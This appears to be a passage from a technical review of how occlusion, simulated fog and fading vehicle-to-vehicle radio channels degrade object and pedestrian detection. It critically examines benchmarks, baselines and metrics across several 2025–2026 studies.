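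The program overlaid the infrared images with the same kind of cloud texture that ImageNet-C uses for photographs, so these figures measure how the detector responds to that texture. They are weak evidence of how well a thermal camera works in real fog, which affects thermal radiation differently from visible light, by an amount that depends on droplet size.

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from very large collections of captioned images. Pathak and colleagues studied six families of them, mainly with pixelation, turbulence and motion blur, and found that robustness depended mostly on the backbone. They report a similar pattern for fog. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their clean scores, even when the rest of the design and the amount of training data differed, and large transformer backbones kept the most. Language helped little once the visual features had degraded.

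This agrees with Michaelis and colleagues, who found that retention rises with stronger backbones. In their tests, retention stayed at about 50% with more elaborate components after the backbone. Later stages cannot recover a faint pedestrian that the backbone fails to pick up.

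## Controlled experiments and labelled data on occlusion

Researchers study occlusion in two main ways. Some paste an occluder onto a clear image, so each occluded object has its own clean baseline, as with simulated fog. Others sort the objects in real scenes by how much of each is hidden. This keeps the occluders realistic, but it compares occluded objects with different, unoccluded ones.

### Pasting occluders onto clear images

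Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, pasted occluders onto photographs of 196 types of car. A program drew a random mask and filled it with plain grey or with foliage, smoke or rubble cut from other photographs. The car, its pose, its size in the image and the lighting stayed the same, so only the occluder could explain a change in accuracy. The task was to name the type of car, so small details mattered more than they would for a detector.

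A pasted bush casts no shadow on the car and may hang in mid-air. A random mask is about as likely to cover the roof as the wheels, whereas parked cars on a street mostly hide people's legs. Gijzen and colleagues define severity as the share of the image that the occluder covers, so a severity of 50% can hide more or less than half of the car.

A classifier trained only on clear images lost accuracy as the covered area grew. With the same area covered, it lost more under foliage and rubble than under smoke or plain grey, so the extra loss must come from the occluder's appearance. Gijzen and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the classifier, using the same mask for each type of occluder. With grey, these were mostly visible parts of the car, but with foliage or rubble they were often on the occluder. Leaves and broken stone are full of edges and small shapes, which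 a network can probably mistake for details of the object. Tests that hide objects behind grey rectangles therefore tend to understate the loss caused by foliage.

The OASIC method uses this finding. It looks for regions that differ from clear reference images of cars, paints them grey and estimates how much of the image they cover. It then uses this estimate to pick one of several classifiers, each trained with a different maximum level of occlusion. No single classifier was best at every level of occlusion, and each did best near the maximum it was trained on.

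Gijzen and colleagues compared methods by the area under the curve of accuracy plotted against hidden share. OASIC's area was 23.7 points larger than that of the classifier trained on clear images and 18.5 points larger than that of one trained on images with pasted foliage. If the hidden share runs from 0 to 1, these differences are average accuracy gains in percentage points.

OASIC has trouble finding the occluder when it covers most of the image. For rubble, the chance that a covered pixel got a higher anomaly rating than an uncovered one fell from 94% when a fifth of the image was covered to 58% when four fifths were. Random guessing would give 50%. Average precision rose from 75% to 84%, but the score expected from random guessing rose much more, from about 20% to 80%.

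Training on artificial occlusion does not reliably help detectors handle natural occlusion. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x detectors on images with parts erased. On KITTI, erasing a regular grid of squares raised mAP@50 for the hard cases by 0.041. On CityPersons, a set of street scenes with labelled pedestrians, hiding random patches lowered it by 0.004. On 350 street images from Lagos, the grid-trained detector averaged 0.415, against 0.448 without the grid, but its runs varied too much to establish a real loss.

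Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visible Evidence*, tested a method for counting partly and fully hidden objects under both designs. Compared with an earlier counter, it cut the average counting error by 20% and 48% on two test sets with added occluders, and by 66% on KINS, which has natural occlusion. The 28-point gap between the two artificial sets is larger than the 18-point gap between the better of them and KINS, so the choice of images can matter as much as whether the occlusion is natural.

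### What "heavy" means on different scales

Most datasets group objects into a few levels of occlusion. The table includes the CityPersons subsets as Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) give them in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. It also includes the occlusion labels from KAIST, a dataset of paired colour and thermal street images that Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du (2026) use in *Strip-Fusion*.

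| Dataset | Type of occlusion | Levels | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccludedPASCAL3D+ | pasted | 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% hidden | measured share |
| OVIS (video) | natural | slight, moderate, heavy | annotators' labels |
| KITTI | natural | fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded, unknown | annotators' labels |
| CityPersons | natural | bare (up to 10% hidden), partial (10–35%), heavy (over 35%) | visible box divided by full box |
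| KAIST | natural | none, partial, heavy | annotators' labels |

A pedestrian who is 40% hidden counts as "heavy" occlusion in CityPersons, but falls on the border between the two lowest occlusion levels in OccludedPASCAL3D+. A KITTI annotator might well label the same person "partly occluded". Onyenweaku and colleagues count both "largely occluded" and "unknown" pedestrians in KITTI as heavy, so some of their heavy cases have no known level of occlusion. Robot benchmarks use similar grades, such as the light, medium and heavy scenes in *LIBERO-Occ* (2026).

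An occlusion percentage depends on which areas are compared. CityPersons compares a box around the visible parts of a person with a box around the whole body. A person behind railings can therefore count as almost fully visible, because the two boxes are nearly the same size. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) divides the visible area of a road user by the area of a box around the road user, and counts the road user as hidden if the result is below 0.4. Even an unobstructed person doesn't fill the box. If they fill 60% of it, hiding a third of the person is enough to lower the score to 0.4.

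A more exact method is to render a simulated scene twice, with and without the occluders, and count the pixels that disappear. Onyenweaku and colleagues did this for 3,293 pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. They counted anyone less than 80% visible as occluded, which requires far less occlusion than "heavy" does in any of these datasets. The hidden share is exact and the occluders are placed properly in the scene, but the images are synthetic.

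### Miss rates by occlusion level

Pedestrian benchmarks usually report a log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds. These thresholds allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. Feifel and colleagues list log-average miss rates for CityPersons by occlusion subset. The "reasonable" subset, which researchers quote most often, combines the "bare" and "partial" occlusion subsets.

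| Detector | Reasonable | Bare | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 8.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | not given | not given | 32.6% |

These detectors are several years old, so the table is more useful for its pattern than for current miss rates. BGCNet and F2DNet are almost equal on the reasonable subset but differ by 11 points on heavy occlusion. For the three detectors with full results, the miss rate rises by 2 to 3 points from bare to partial and by 36 to 39 points from partial to heavy. The heavy subset covers everything from 35% to 100% hidden, so the miss rate could rise steadily within that range rather than jump at 35%.

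Newer results from Onyenweaku and colleagues show a similar order. Their YOLOv8x detectors, trained and tested on KITTI, missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. The 27% can't be compared directly with the CityPersons figures, because the two benchmarks define occlusion levels and miss rate differently.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how the rate of missed pedestrians depends on which part of the body is hidden. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using labels that mark 17 points on each body as visible or hidden. They kept detections with a confidence of at least 0.25 and compared the miss rate when each point was hidden with the rate when it was visible. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the lower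 body (hips, knees and ankles) was hidden. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

Hiding the lower body reduced detection the most, but the comparison probably understates the effect of hiding the head. A point also counts as hidden if the person's own body covers it, so the eyes of someone facing away count as hidden even when no other object blocks them. The detectors missed people facing away less often than people facing the camera, which makes hidden eyes look less harmful. The effects of hiding different points are also hard to separate, because a car that hides someone's ankles often hides the knees as well. Hidden feet may cause some misses because the detector has to estimate where the full-body box ends.

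The effect varied widely between detectors. A hidden left ankle added 6.4 points to the miss rate of a Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians, and 32.7 points to that of a general-purpose YOLOv12 detector. The effect also depended on the confidence threshold. For F2DNet, the same hidden ankle added 11.7 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 21.2 points at 0.5. A curve of miss rate against occlusion therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

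### Distance and other differences between the groups

Occluded pedestrians tend to be farther away, because there is more room for something to stand between them and the camera. In KITTI, Onyenweaku and colleagues found an average distance of 16.9 m for occluded pedestrians and 13.2 m for visible ones. A person would appear about 22% shorter in the image at 16.9 m than at 13.2 m, and people who appear smaller are harder to detect even when fully visible.

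Distance alone can make occlusion appear to increase missed detections. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people within 15 m and 15% of those beyond, whether or not anything is in front of them. If 30% of visible people and 60% of occluded people are beyond 15 m, it misses 8% of the visible group and 11% of the occluded group. Comparing people at similar distances would remove this difference.

Onyenweaku and colleagues built a score to tell whether a detected pedestrian is occluded, using two estimates of the person's distance. One comes from the height of the detection box, which usually covers the whole body even when part is hidden. The other is the distance to the nearest visible surface in the box, as estimated by a network. If a car stands in front of the person, the nearest surface is the car, so the second estimate is too short. For one occluded pedestrian, the two estimates were 20.8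 m and 13.6 m, and for a visible one they were 10.5 m and 10.7 m.

The score might merely pick out distant people, so the researchers compared it with true distance, measured by LiDAR, within narrow distance bands. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a heavily occluded pedestrian above a fully visible one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Distance from camera | Occlusion score | True distance alone |
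|---|---|---|
| All distances | 0.909 | 0.624 |
| 5–10 m | 0.917 | 0.594 |
| 10–20 m | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Over 20 m | 0.925 | 0.469 |

Across all distances, true distance partly predicts who is occluded. Within each distance band, its predictions are close to chance, while the occlusion score works about as well as it does across all distances. The score therefore detects something other than distance. The result for the nearest band is the least certain because that band includes only 10 different heavily occluded people. The score works less well for partly occluded pedestrians, with a value of 0.775 across all distances.

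A further test shows that the bands are needed because the overall score alone can hide most of a problem. The researchers added 4 m to every estimate from the depth network, which made the score depend strongly on distance. The overall score fell only from 0.909 to 0.876, but the score in the weakest band fell from 0.894 to 0.800.

They did not report the detector's miss rates in the same bands, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 3% and 27% comes from distance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they repeated their analysis on pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, the effects of hidden body parts hardly changed, so small size is unlikely to explain most of the loss.

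Pose can also differ between the groups. The eight detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent, a rough sign of walking. If people behind parked cars are more often standing still, waiting to cross, some of the apparent harm from occlusion is an effect of pose.

The clean and occluded images can also come from different settings. The Occluded Groceries dataset, which King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) use in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, has 250 clean images of items photographed in isolation and 500 occluded images of items in cupboards, on counters and in refrigerators. The annotators also treated shadows and uneven light as occlusion. A drop in performance between the two sets would therefore combine the effects of occlusion, background and lighting. Background does seem to matter,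 since recall on occluded items rose from 70.3% to 85.5% when King and colleagues trained a separate detector for each type of scene.

Researchers using natural scenes can reduce these problems by matching each occluded object with a visible one of similar size, distance, pose and setting. Matching controls only for recorded differences, whereas pasting also controls for unrecorded ones.

### Crowds

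Feifel and colleagues distinguish crowd occlusion, in which one person hides another, from occlusion by the surroundings, such as cars, signs and plants. Of the 2,549 pedestrians they categorised in the CityPersons validation set, 438 were hidden mainly by other people, 364 by the surroundings and 130 by both.

A detector can find two overlapping people and still lose one when it deletes duplicate boxes. Feifel and colleagues' detectors delete the less confident of two boxes with an IoU above 0.5. A higher limit would keep more boxes around people standing behind others, but also more duplicates around people standing alone.

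The network can also fail earlier, when its internal responses to neighbouring people merge into one blob. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows examples of this in a standard detector on CrowdHuman, a dataset of dense crowds. The paper's proposed detector keeps the responses separate. The pictures were selected, so they do not show how common the fault is.

Pathak and colleagues tested detectors on pixelated versions of everyday photographs. The detectors kept a smaller share of their clean score when objects were small or when an image contained more than about three, but the degree of overlap between objects made hardly any difference. The clean images contained the same overlaps, so any loss from overlap was already part of the clean score. The result therefore shows only that overlap does not make the loss from pixelation much worse, not that overlap is harmless.

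### Adding a second viewpoint

*Reason-to-Transmit* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested collaborative perception in a simulated square world with 20 objects. Four agents look into it from different sides, each with a 90-degree field of view. Walls block their lines of sight, with 3 for low occlusion, 6 for medium and 10 for high. The agents can exchange the features their networks extract.

Reason-to-Transmit is a small network that chooses which features to send, based partly on where the other agents are. The table compares its AP when limited to half of the features with the AP from sending nothing and from sending everything.

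| Occlusion | No communication | Reason-to-Transmit | Everything sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.188 | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.181 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| High | 0.159 | 0.205 | 0.203 |

AP was higher with communication under high occlusion than without it under low occlusion, so sharing more than made up for the additional walls. Sharing raised AP at every occlusion level but did little to reduce the loss as occlusion increased. From low to high occlusion, AP fell by 0.029 without communication, 0.027 with Reason-to-Transmit and 0.033 when the agents sent everything.

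The nearly constant gain suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with walls. AP covers the whole scene, including objects outside an agent's field of view, which the agent could not detect alone even if there were no walls. A test of whether sharing helps with occlusion would score only objects within the agent's field of view and range but hidden behind a wall.

Bansal and Gangwani stress that their method did best under high occlusion, but it beat sending everything by only 0.002, while results varied by 0.004 to 0.006 between training runs. Their headline gain of 58% from communication comes from a separate set of five runs, in which AP without communication averaged 0.145 and varied by 0.053. The gains in the table are between 23% and 29%. Randomly losing half of the packets barely changed AP, but the experiment used a simulated grid, which is weak evidence for how a real radio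 link would affect a car.

### When almost nothing is visible

When a detector misses a pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a van, a benchmark can count the miss, ignore it, or report it separately. This choice can change the reported miss rate a great deal. Suppose 70 of 100 pedestrians are mostly visible, and the detector misses 9% of them and 45% of the other 30. The overall miss rate is about 20%, but a benchmark that leaves out the 30 would report 9%.

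The reasonable subset of CityPersons leaves out heavily occluded pedestrians. This keeps doubtful cases from dominating the score, but Feifel and colleagues show an example in which it also excludes a pedestrian standing right in front of the car. They propose a separate score for people in the foreground, which they define by braking distance. At 30 km/h, their formula gives a distance of 22 m, where a person is about 190 pixels tall in the image.

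The new score changed the ranking of the detectors the researchers trained. Of four designs, one with an FPN-ResNet-50 backbone had the worst average miss rate on the reasonable subset (11.6%) but the second best in the foreground (4.5%). The reasonable subset contains mostly distant people, so it favours detectors that are good at finding them. But the foreground score excludes anyone the researchers' rules class as heavily occluded, so it would omit a person stepping out from behind a van a few metres ahead.

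Chahe and colleagues instead measure how much a hidden road user matters to the car's plan. They use a planning program that gives probabilities for where the car will be over the next few seconds. They run it with every road user included and again with only the visible ones, and measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A hidden road user's importance is how much that difference shrinks when they add that road user to the visible ones. A parked car hidden behind a building would probably score close to zero. In one scene, the most important hidden road user was a truck with a visibility score of 0.15 that was about to pull out from a construction gate.

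This ranking separates dangerous misses from harmless ones, but it depends on the planner. If the planner gives too little weight to pedestrians, a hidden pedestrian will be ranked as unimportant. Chahe and colleagues also tested whether AI models could describe the most important hidden road users from the images. Without further training, the best model agreed with the reference descriptions 44% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote those descriptions with access to the road user's true type and position, so they are not independent observations of what the images show.

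Counting tasks can set a stricter standard. Arib and colleagues include fully hidden objects in the correct total, so a program that counts only visible objects undercounts. This is reasonable for stock on a shelf, where the visible items indicate how many are behind them, but less reasonable for a street, where the view can be the same whether or not a child is behind a van.

If a van completely hides a pedestrian, a detector working from a single image has no basis for drawing a box, so counting a miss would not help engineers compare detectors. But the car can still hit the pedestrian, so the miss should count against the whole system, which could have remembered the person from an earlier frame, received a message from a roadside camera, or slowed down before passing the van.

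## Simulations of fading radio channels

A message from another vehicle can reveal a pedestrian behind a van, but only if it arrives in usable form. Most evidence on how fading affects detection that relies on such messages comes from simulation. Researchers take sensor data from several vehicles, pass the messages one would send another through a mathematical model of a radio channel, and measure detection at different signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs).

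### The usual experiment

SComCP, the joint-coding system from Gan and colleagues, shows how such an experiment works. The receiving vehicle, usually called the ego vehicle, and a partner vehicle each scan the scene with a LiDAR. The partner converts its points to the ego vehicle's coordinates, and the researchers assume exact positions and no delay for this step. A network called PointPillars then sorts the points into a grid seen from above and computes a list of numbers, or features, for each cell. Most cells contain no object, so a second network keeps only the cells that matter for detection, about 0.14% of the grid in the main test.

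The partner encodes the chosen features and sends them over the simulated channel. The ego vehicle decodes them, merges them with its own features and draws three-dimensional boxes. The researchers calculate AP over the whole test set at each SNR, which gives a degradation curve with SNR as the severity. Every method transmits the same number of symbols, because sending more would let a method protect its data better.

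Many of these studies use OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset with 2,170 test frames and partner vehicles up to 70 m away. V2XSet, also simulated, adds roadside sensors. V2V4Real contains about 20,000 LiDAR frames that real cars recorded over 410 km of road, but researchers still have to simulate the radio link.

The simplest channel models are AWGN, Rayleigh and Rician. The WINNER II model adds groups of reflections, each with its own delays and Doppler shift (the change in frequency that movement causes). In a non-stationary vehicle-to-vehicle channel, the statistics change during the drive as both cars and the reflecting objects change speed and direction.

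The channel gain in SComCP does not depend on the scene, so the test doesn't reproduce the case in which one truck blocks both the ego vehicle's view and the radio path.

### SComCP and CoDS

Gan and colleagues trained SComCP only on a Rayleigh channel but tested it on both Rayleigh and AWGN channels. They plot the AP curves and give the main gaps as percentages. At 0 dB on the AWGN channel, SComCP's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 1.3% below the AP achieved when a perfect link carried the whole feature map. SComCP beat an earlier joint-coding system by 4.0% at that threshold and by 8.8% at 0.7. All the methods did worse on the Rayleigh channel, including SComCP, even though it was trained on that channel.

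A gap of 1.3% could mean that the link is excellent or that it hardly matters. If the ego vehicle finds most cars by itself, AP stays close to the perfect-link score even with a useless partner. The experiment has no result for a vehicle working alone, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

*CoDS* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added that result in a later experiment on the same dataset. Its digital system describes each chosen cell by one entry from each of four shared lists of 64 entries, which takes 24 bits. A standard error-correcting code protects the bits, and the sender adjusts the modulation and the code to the SNR. With compressed features and no transmission errors, AP was 0.870 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.753 at 0.7.

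The receiver in CoDS also uses the channel decoder's certainty about the bits to estimate whether each feature has arrived correctly. It discards the doubtful ones, on the reasoning that a wrong feature does more harm than a missing one. On a Rayleigh channel at −10 dB, this raised AP by 17.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 24.6% at 0.7. At 20 dB, the gains were 0.9% and 1.3%.

This test used 16-QAM with half of the transmitted bits serving as check bits. That scheme needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least about 4.8 dB in theory, so almost nothing can arrive intact at −10 dB. The 17.1% is therefore roughly what the ego vehicle gains by ignoring its partner instead of merging corrupted features. The filter keeps performance from falling below about what the ego vehicle achieves alone, a protection that joint coding lacks.

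At −10 dB on an AWGN channel, CoDS fell towards the score of a vehicle working alone, and a joint-coding system adapted from SComCP did better. At 20 dB, CoDS was ahead of that system by 3.8%. At 5 dB, CoDS did better when bandwidth allowed only a few transmitted symbols, but the joint-coding system overtook it with more symbols because the fixed lists limit how much detail CoDS can convey.

### A link that is worse than none

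Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest numbers in *Coop-WD*, which uses the V2V4Real recordings. They trained on a non-stationary vehicle-to-vehicle channel at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of 15 to 20 dB, then tested on that channel and two not seen in training, at SNRs down to 0 dB.

The starting point is plain fusion, which merges whatever features arrive. A weighting network improves on this by comparing the partner's features with the ego vehicle's and multiplying all of them by one number between 0 and 1. Coop-WD then repairs the weighted features with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in steps. Each table cell gives AP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. A vehicle working alone scored 0.398 and 0.220.

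| Channel | SNR | Plain fusion | Weighting only | Coop-WD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rician | 0 dB | 0.141 / 0.042 | 0.481 / 0.280 | 0.483 / 0.264 |
| Rician | 10 dB | 0.387 / 0.152 | 0.470 / 0.271 | 0.534 / 0.285 |
| Rician | 20 dB | 0.494 / 0.232 | 0.461 / 0.265 | 0.549 / 0.286 |
| WINNER II | 0 dB | 0.095 / 0.036 | 0.447 / 0.242 | 0.462 / 0.266 |
| WINNER II | 10 dB | 0.336 / 0.129 | 0.492 / 0.237 | 0.586 / 0.305 |
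| WINNER II | 20 dB | 0.479 / 0.206 | 0.545 / 0.222 | 0.623 / 0.330 |
| Non-stationary | 0 dB | 0.024 / 0.008 | 0.483 / 0.273 | 0.487 / 0.260 |
| Non-stationary | 10 dB | 0.103 / 0.046 | 0.522 / 0.273 | 0.543 / 0.288 |
| Non-stationary | 20 dB | 0.398 / 0.209 | 0.553 / 0.232 | 0.617 / 0.309 |

With plain fusion, the ego vehicle did worse than it would have alone on all three channels at 0 dB and 10 dB. At 20 dB on the non-stationary channel, it only matched the lone vehicle's score at a threshold of 0.5 and fell slightly below it at 0.7, even though it had been trained on that channel.

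The receiver's correction for fading probably contributes to these very low scores. The receiver divides the received values by its estimate of the channel gain. When the gain is close to zero, this magnifies the noise, and the fusion network receives large random numbers in place of features. Errors in the estimate lower the scores further. When Liu and colleagues added such errors on the non-stationary channel, plain fusion at 20 dB fell from 0.398 to 0.318, while Coop-WD fell only from 0.617 to 0.600.

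Weighting alone removes most of the harm, but the lone-vehicle baseline may be too low to show whether cooperation helps. On the Rician channel, the weighted system scored slightly higher at 0 dB than at 20 dB. The weight is usually close to zero when distortion is severe, so the 0.481 at 0 dB should come mostly from the ego vehicle's own features. Yet the vehicle working alone scored only 0.398. A better no-link baseline would be the same trained network with its partner's features set to zero, which might score close to 0.48. If it did, Coop-WD's result at 0 dB would show only that the radio link does no harm.

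A better link can also lower the score. On the non-stationary channel, the weighted system's AP at a threshold of 0.7 fell from 0.273 at 10 dB to 0.232 at 20 dB. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the weighting, which they say amplifies noise because the weight rises as the signal improves and admits features that still contain some distortion.

The repair step adds processing time: plain fusion took 24 milliseconds per frame, while Coop-WD took 69. With five vehicles on OPV2V, Coop-WD took about 166 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 m in that time. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version that skips the repair when the weight is below 0.6. At 0 dB on the non-stationary channel, this cut the time to 27 milliseconds and lowered AP only from 0.487 to 0.481.

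### Two baselines

A perfect link gives the clean baseline for a fading experiment, but the experiment also needs the score with no link. With both, one can calculate how much of the partner's help survives:

share of help kept = (score − no-link score) / (perfect-link score − no-link score)

Suppose a car detects 90% of pedestrians over a perfect link and 50% with no link. If fading lowers recall to 65%, retention is 72%, but the car keeps only 37.5% of the recall gained from the link. If corrupted features lower recall to 40%, retention is 44% and the share of the gain kept is −25%. The negative value means that the car would detect more pedestrians with its radio off, which retention alone doesn't show.

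The SComCP experiment has a perfect-link score but no no-link score, and the main Coop-WD results have the reverse. The CoDS experiments include both.

How much a vehicle has to lose also depends on its own sensors. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, simulated groups of vehicles with different sensors at 20 dB on an AWGN channel. Each cell gives AP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7:

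| Ego vehicle's sensor | With camera partners | With LiDAR partners |
|---|---|---|
| camera | 0.586 / 0.300 | 0.796 / 0.530 |
| LiDAR | 0.946 / 0.866 | 0.961 / 0.904 |

Replacing camera partners with LiDAR partners raised AP at the stricter threshold by 0.230 for a camera car but by only 0.038 for a LiDAR car. The same outage would therefore probably reduce the camera car's AP far more. A curve measured on a fleet of LiDAR vehicles could make fading look harmless for cars that depend heavily on their partners.

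### Why stricter thresholds usually fall faster

Distorted features can shift a predicted box without removing it. If a car is 2 m wide and the predicted box is the right size, the box can be off sideways by up to 0.67 m and still count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5, or by up to 0.35 m at a threshold of 0.7.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, plain fusion behaved as expected from this geometry. When the SNR on the Rician channel fell from 20 to 10 dB, its AP fell by 22% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 34% at 0.7. In absolute terms, AP fell less at 0.7 (by 0.080) than at 0.5 (by 0.107), because it started lower.

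Coop-WD showed the opposite pattern. Between 20 and 0 dB on the non-stationary channel, it lost 21% of its AP at the looser threshold but only 16% at the stricter one, and it also lost more at the looser threshold on the other two channels. This may be because the system suppresses badly distorted features, leaving mainly the objects that the ego vehicle sees for itself. The vehicle would then miss distant or hidden objects, but its own LiDAR would still place the remaining boxes accurately. The stricter score therefore doesn't necessarily fall faster when the receiver filters out bad features, as it does when they get through.

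### Digital baselines below their threshold

Some of the largest reported advantages of joint coding were measured at SNRs where the digital competitor can't work at all. Li and colleagues designed their 2026 system for robots that act on a description of a scene rather than a picture. The sender identifies the objects, their relations and their attributes, and transmits these. The competing systems transmit the image, sound and text, and a network at the receiver extracts the description from them.

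The table gives each system's object recall at a mean SNR of 0 dB. Object recall is the share of labelled objects that appear among a system's ten most confident guesses. DeepJSCC is an earlier joint-coding network for images.

| Channel | Two digital systems | DeepJSCC | Li and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 0.112 and 0.112 | 0.162 | 0.641 |
| Rician, K = 2 | 0.098 and 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.685 |
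| Rician, K = 8 | 0.093 and 0.094 | 0.151 | 0.733 |

The baselines' scores fell to between 0.09 and 0.16, while the new system found most of the objects. Li and colleagues retrained the baselines for each fading channel, so a lack of training on those channels doesn't explain the gap.

The digital systems, however, always use 16-QAM and make half of the transmitted bits check bits, so 0 dB is well below their threshold of about 6.3 dB. On an AWGN channel at 10 dB, where decoding rarely failed, the errors in their scene descriptions were almost as low as the new system's (0.68 against 0.67; lower is better). The new system's remaining advantage there was its much lower bandwidth use.

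A practical digital radio would switch to a slower, more robust setting when the SNR fell, as the sender in CoDS does. Even among the simple baselines in Lu and colleagues' tests, 16-QAM was better at low SNR and 256-QAM was better above 12 dB, close to its theoretical threshold of 11.8 dB.

The comparison also mixes two changes, because the new system differs in both what it sends and how it sends it. An ordinary digital link could carry the finished description too. The vocabulary has 202 kinds of object and sound, so each label fits in 8 bits and a list of ten fits in 80. With one bit per symbol and three check bits for every data bit, the list would take 320 symbols, while Li and colleagues' system sends 960 values for the object layer alone.

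Under the capacity rule that Li and colleagues apply to their digital baselines, such a link would decode messages at SNRs down to about −5.7 dB. On a Rayleigh channel with a mean SNR of 0 dB, it would deliver about 77% of messages. Object recall without a channel was 0.832, so expected recall would be about 0.64, the same as the new system achieved. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because short messages need more margin than the capacity formula allows, but it suggests that much of the advantage comes from sending a short description instead of an image, rather than from joint coding.

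This objection also applies to the text and sound in the DeepJSCC test. Joint coding of an image has no decoding threshold, but the accompanying text and sound used the same 16-QAM link as the digital baselines. Without a channel, object recall was 0.439 with the image alone and 0.832 with all three inputs, so losing the text and sound could explain a large part of the fall.

A fair test would let the digital system adapt its modulation and code, give it the same information to send, and include SNRs on both sides of its threshold. A score at 0 dB is useful for a robot that has to work at that SNR, but it does not measure the value of joint coding in general.

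### Weather and fading together

Gao, Wang and Ge (2026), in *Domain-Generalized Adaptive Semantic Communication for Collaborative Perception*, tested their system, RSTA, under changes in both weather and channel. They trained it on clear-weather versions of OPV2V and V2XSet with an AWGN channel, then tested it on versions with simulated fog, rain and snow, over both an AWGN channel and a Rayleigh channel not used in training.

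During use, a small part of the receiver keeps learning from unlabeled incoming data. It gives little weight to features that look unreliable, to limit errors from damaged ones. At 12 dB, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 was 63.9 on the AWGN channel and 61.7 on the Rayleigh channel, where a version of DeepJSCC adapted to this task scored 40.9.

The 20.8-point gap between the two systems doesn't measure the harm from fading, because DeepJSCC was trained on only one of the source datasets and wasn't prepared for unfamiliar conditions. A third system, which was trained for such conditions but didn't learn during use, scored 54.5. Better preparation before deployment therefore closes about two thirds of the gap.

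The parts of RSTA that deal with the channel still raised AP. It fell from 61.7 to 59.0 without the training step that makes the decoder behave similarly across channels, and to 59.2 when the receiver learned equally from reliable and unreliable features. At 0 dB, where nearly all features look unreliable, RSTA almost stops learning and loses less than 0.5 points compared with not adapting, while equal weighting loses 1.5 points.

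These results don't show whether the losses from weather and fading multiply. In bad weather, the score fell from 63.9 on the AWGN channel to 61.7 on the Rayleigh channel, which is 97% of the AWGN score. If the losses multiply, the Rayleigh score should also be 97% of the AWGN score in clear weather, but Gao and colleagues don't report clear-weather scores on either channel. They also combine fog, rain and snow in one result, so the effect of fog alone is unknown.

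The actual loss could be larger or smaller than the rule predicts. The ego vehicle depends more on messages in bad weather, so losing them could do more harm. But the weather also degrades the partner's view, so the messages contain less useful information and losing them could do less harm. Four scores from the same scenes, covering clear and foggy weather with good and fading channels, would show which effect is larger. A fifth score with no link would show whether the messages help at all.

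### Lost packets as a stand-in for fading

Many experiments imitate the effects of fading without simulating the radio signal. They delete packets at random, set some features to zero, or deliver messages late. These tests are easy to run with any detector, but each reproduces only one consequence of fading.

Deleting a packet or blanking a feature removes information without adding anything false. This is a reasonable model of a digital link whose receiver detects and discards damaged packets, but a poor one of joint coding, where noise changes the features and the receiver may still merge the corrupted features.

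Fading can delay data indirectly, when a sender has to repeat a failed message. The data then arrives intact but out of date. If a car 4.5 m long travels at 50 km/h and its reported position is 100 milliseconds old, the reported box lies 1.4 m behind the car. Its IoU with the car's true box is then about 0.53, which barely passes a threshold of 0.5 and fails one of 0.7.

Deleted packets and noisy channels can reduce detection performance by very different amounts. In the grid world of Bansal and Gangwani, Reason-to-Transmit's AP fell by about 1%, from 0.225 to 0.223, when half of the packets were deleted. The AP of a second method, modelled on Where2comm, fell from 0.226 to 0.225. Liu and colleagues ran Where2comm itself on V2XSet over their non-stationary channel. Its AP at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.728 at 20 dB, 0.312 at 10 dB and 0.029 at 0 dB.

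The two experiments differ in their data, detectors and fusion networks, so their different results can't be attributed to the type of disturbance alone. With Coop-WD's weighting and repair added, Where2comm scored 0.691 at 0 dB, which suggests that its collapse came from merging corrupted features. Without these additions, Where2comm scored higher than another fusion method, V2X-ViT, at 20 dB (0.728 against 0.664) but far lower at 0 dB (0.029 against 0.325), so comparing the two only on a good link would favor the more fragile method.

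Bansal and Gangwani's test was also unlikely to find much harm, because the messages contained more than the detector needed. Sending a random tenth of the features gave an AP of 0.231, against 0.230 for sending all of them. In the packet-loss test, the agents sent half of their features, so about a quarter still arrived when half of the packets were lost. Without any communication, AP under the same level of occlusion was 0.181. If each loss had removed all the benefit of communication at that moment, AP would have been 0.203 by the mixture formula, instead of the measured 0.223. The test shows that the messages are highly redundant, but gives little evidence about what happens when a whole link drops out.

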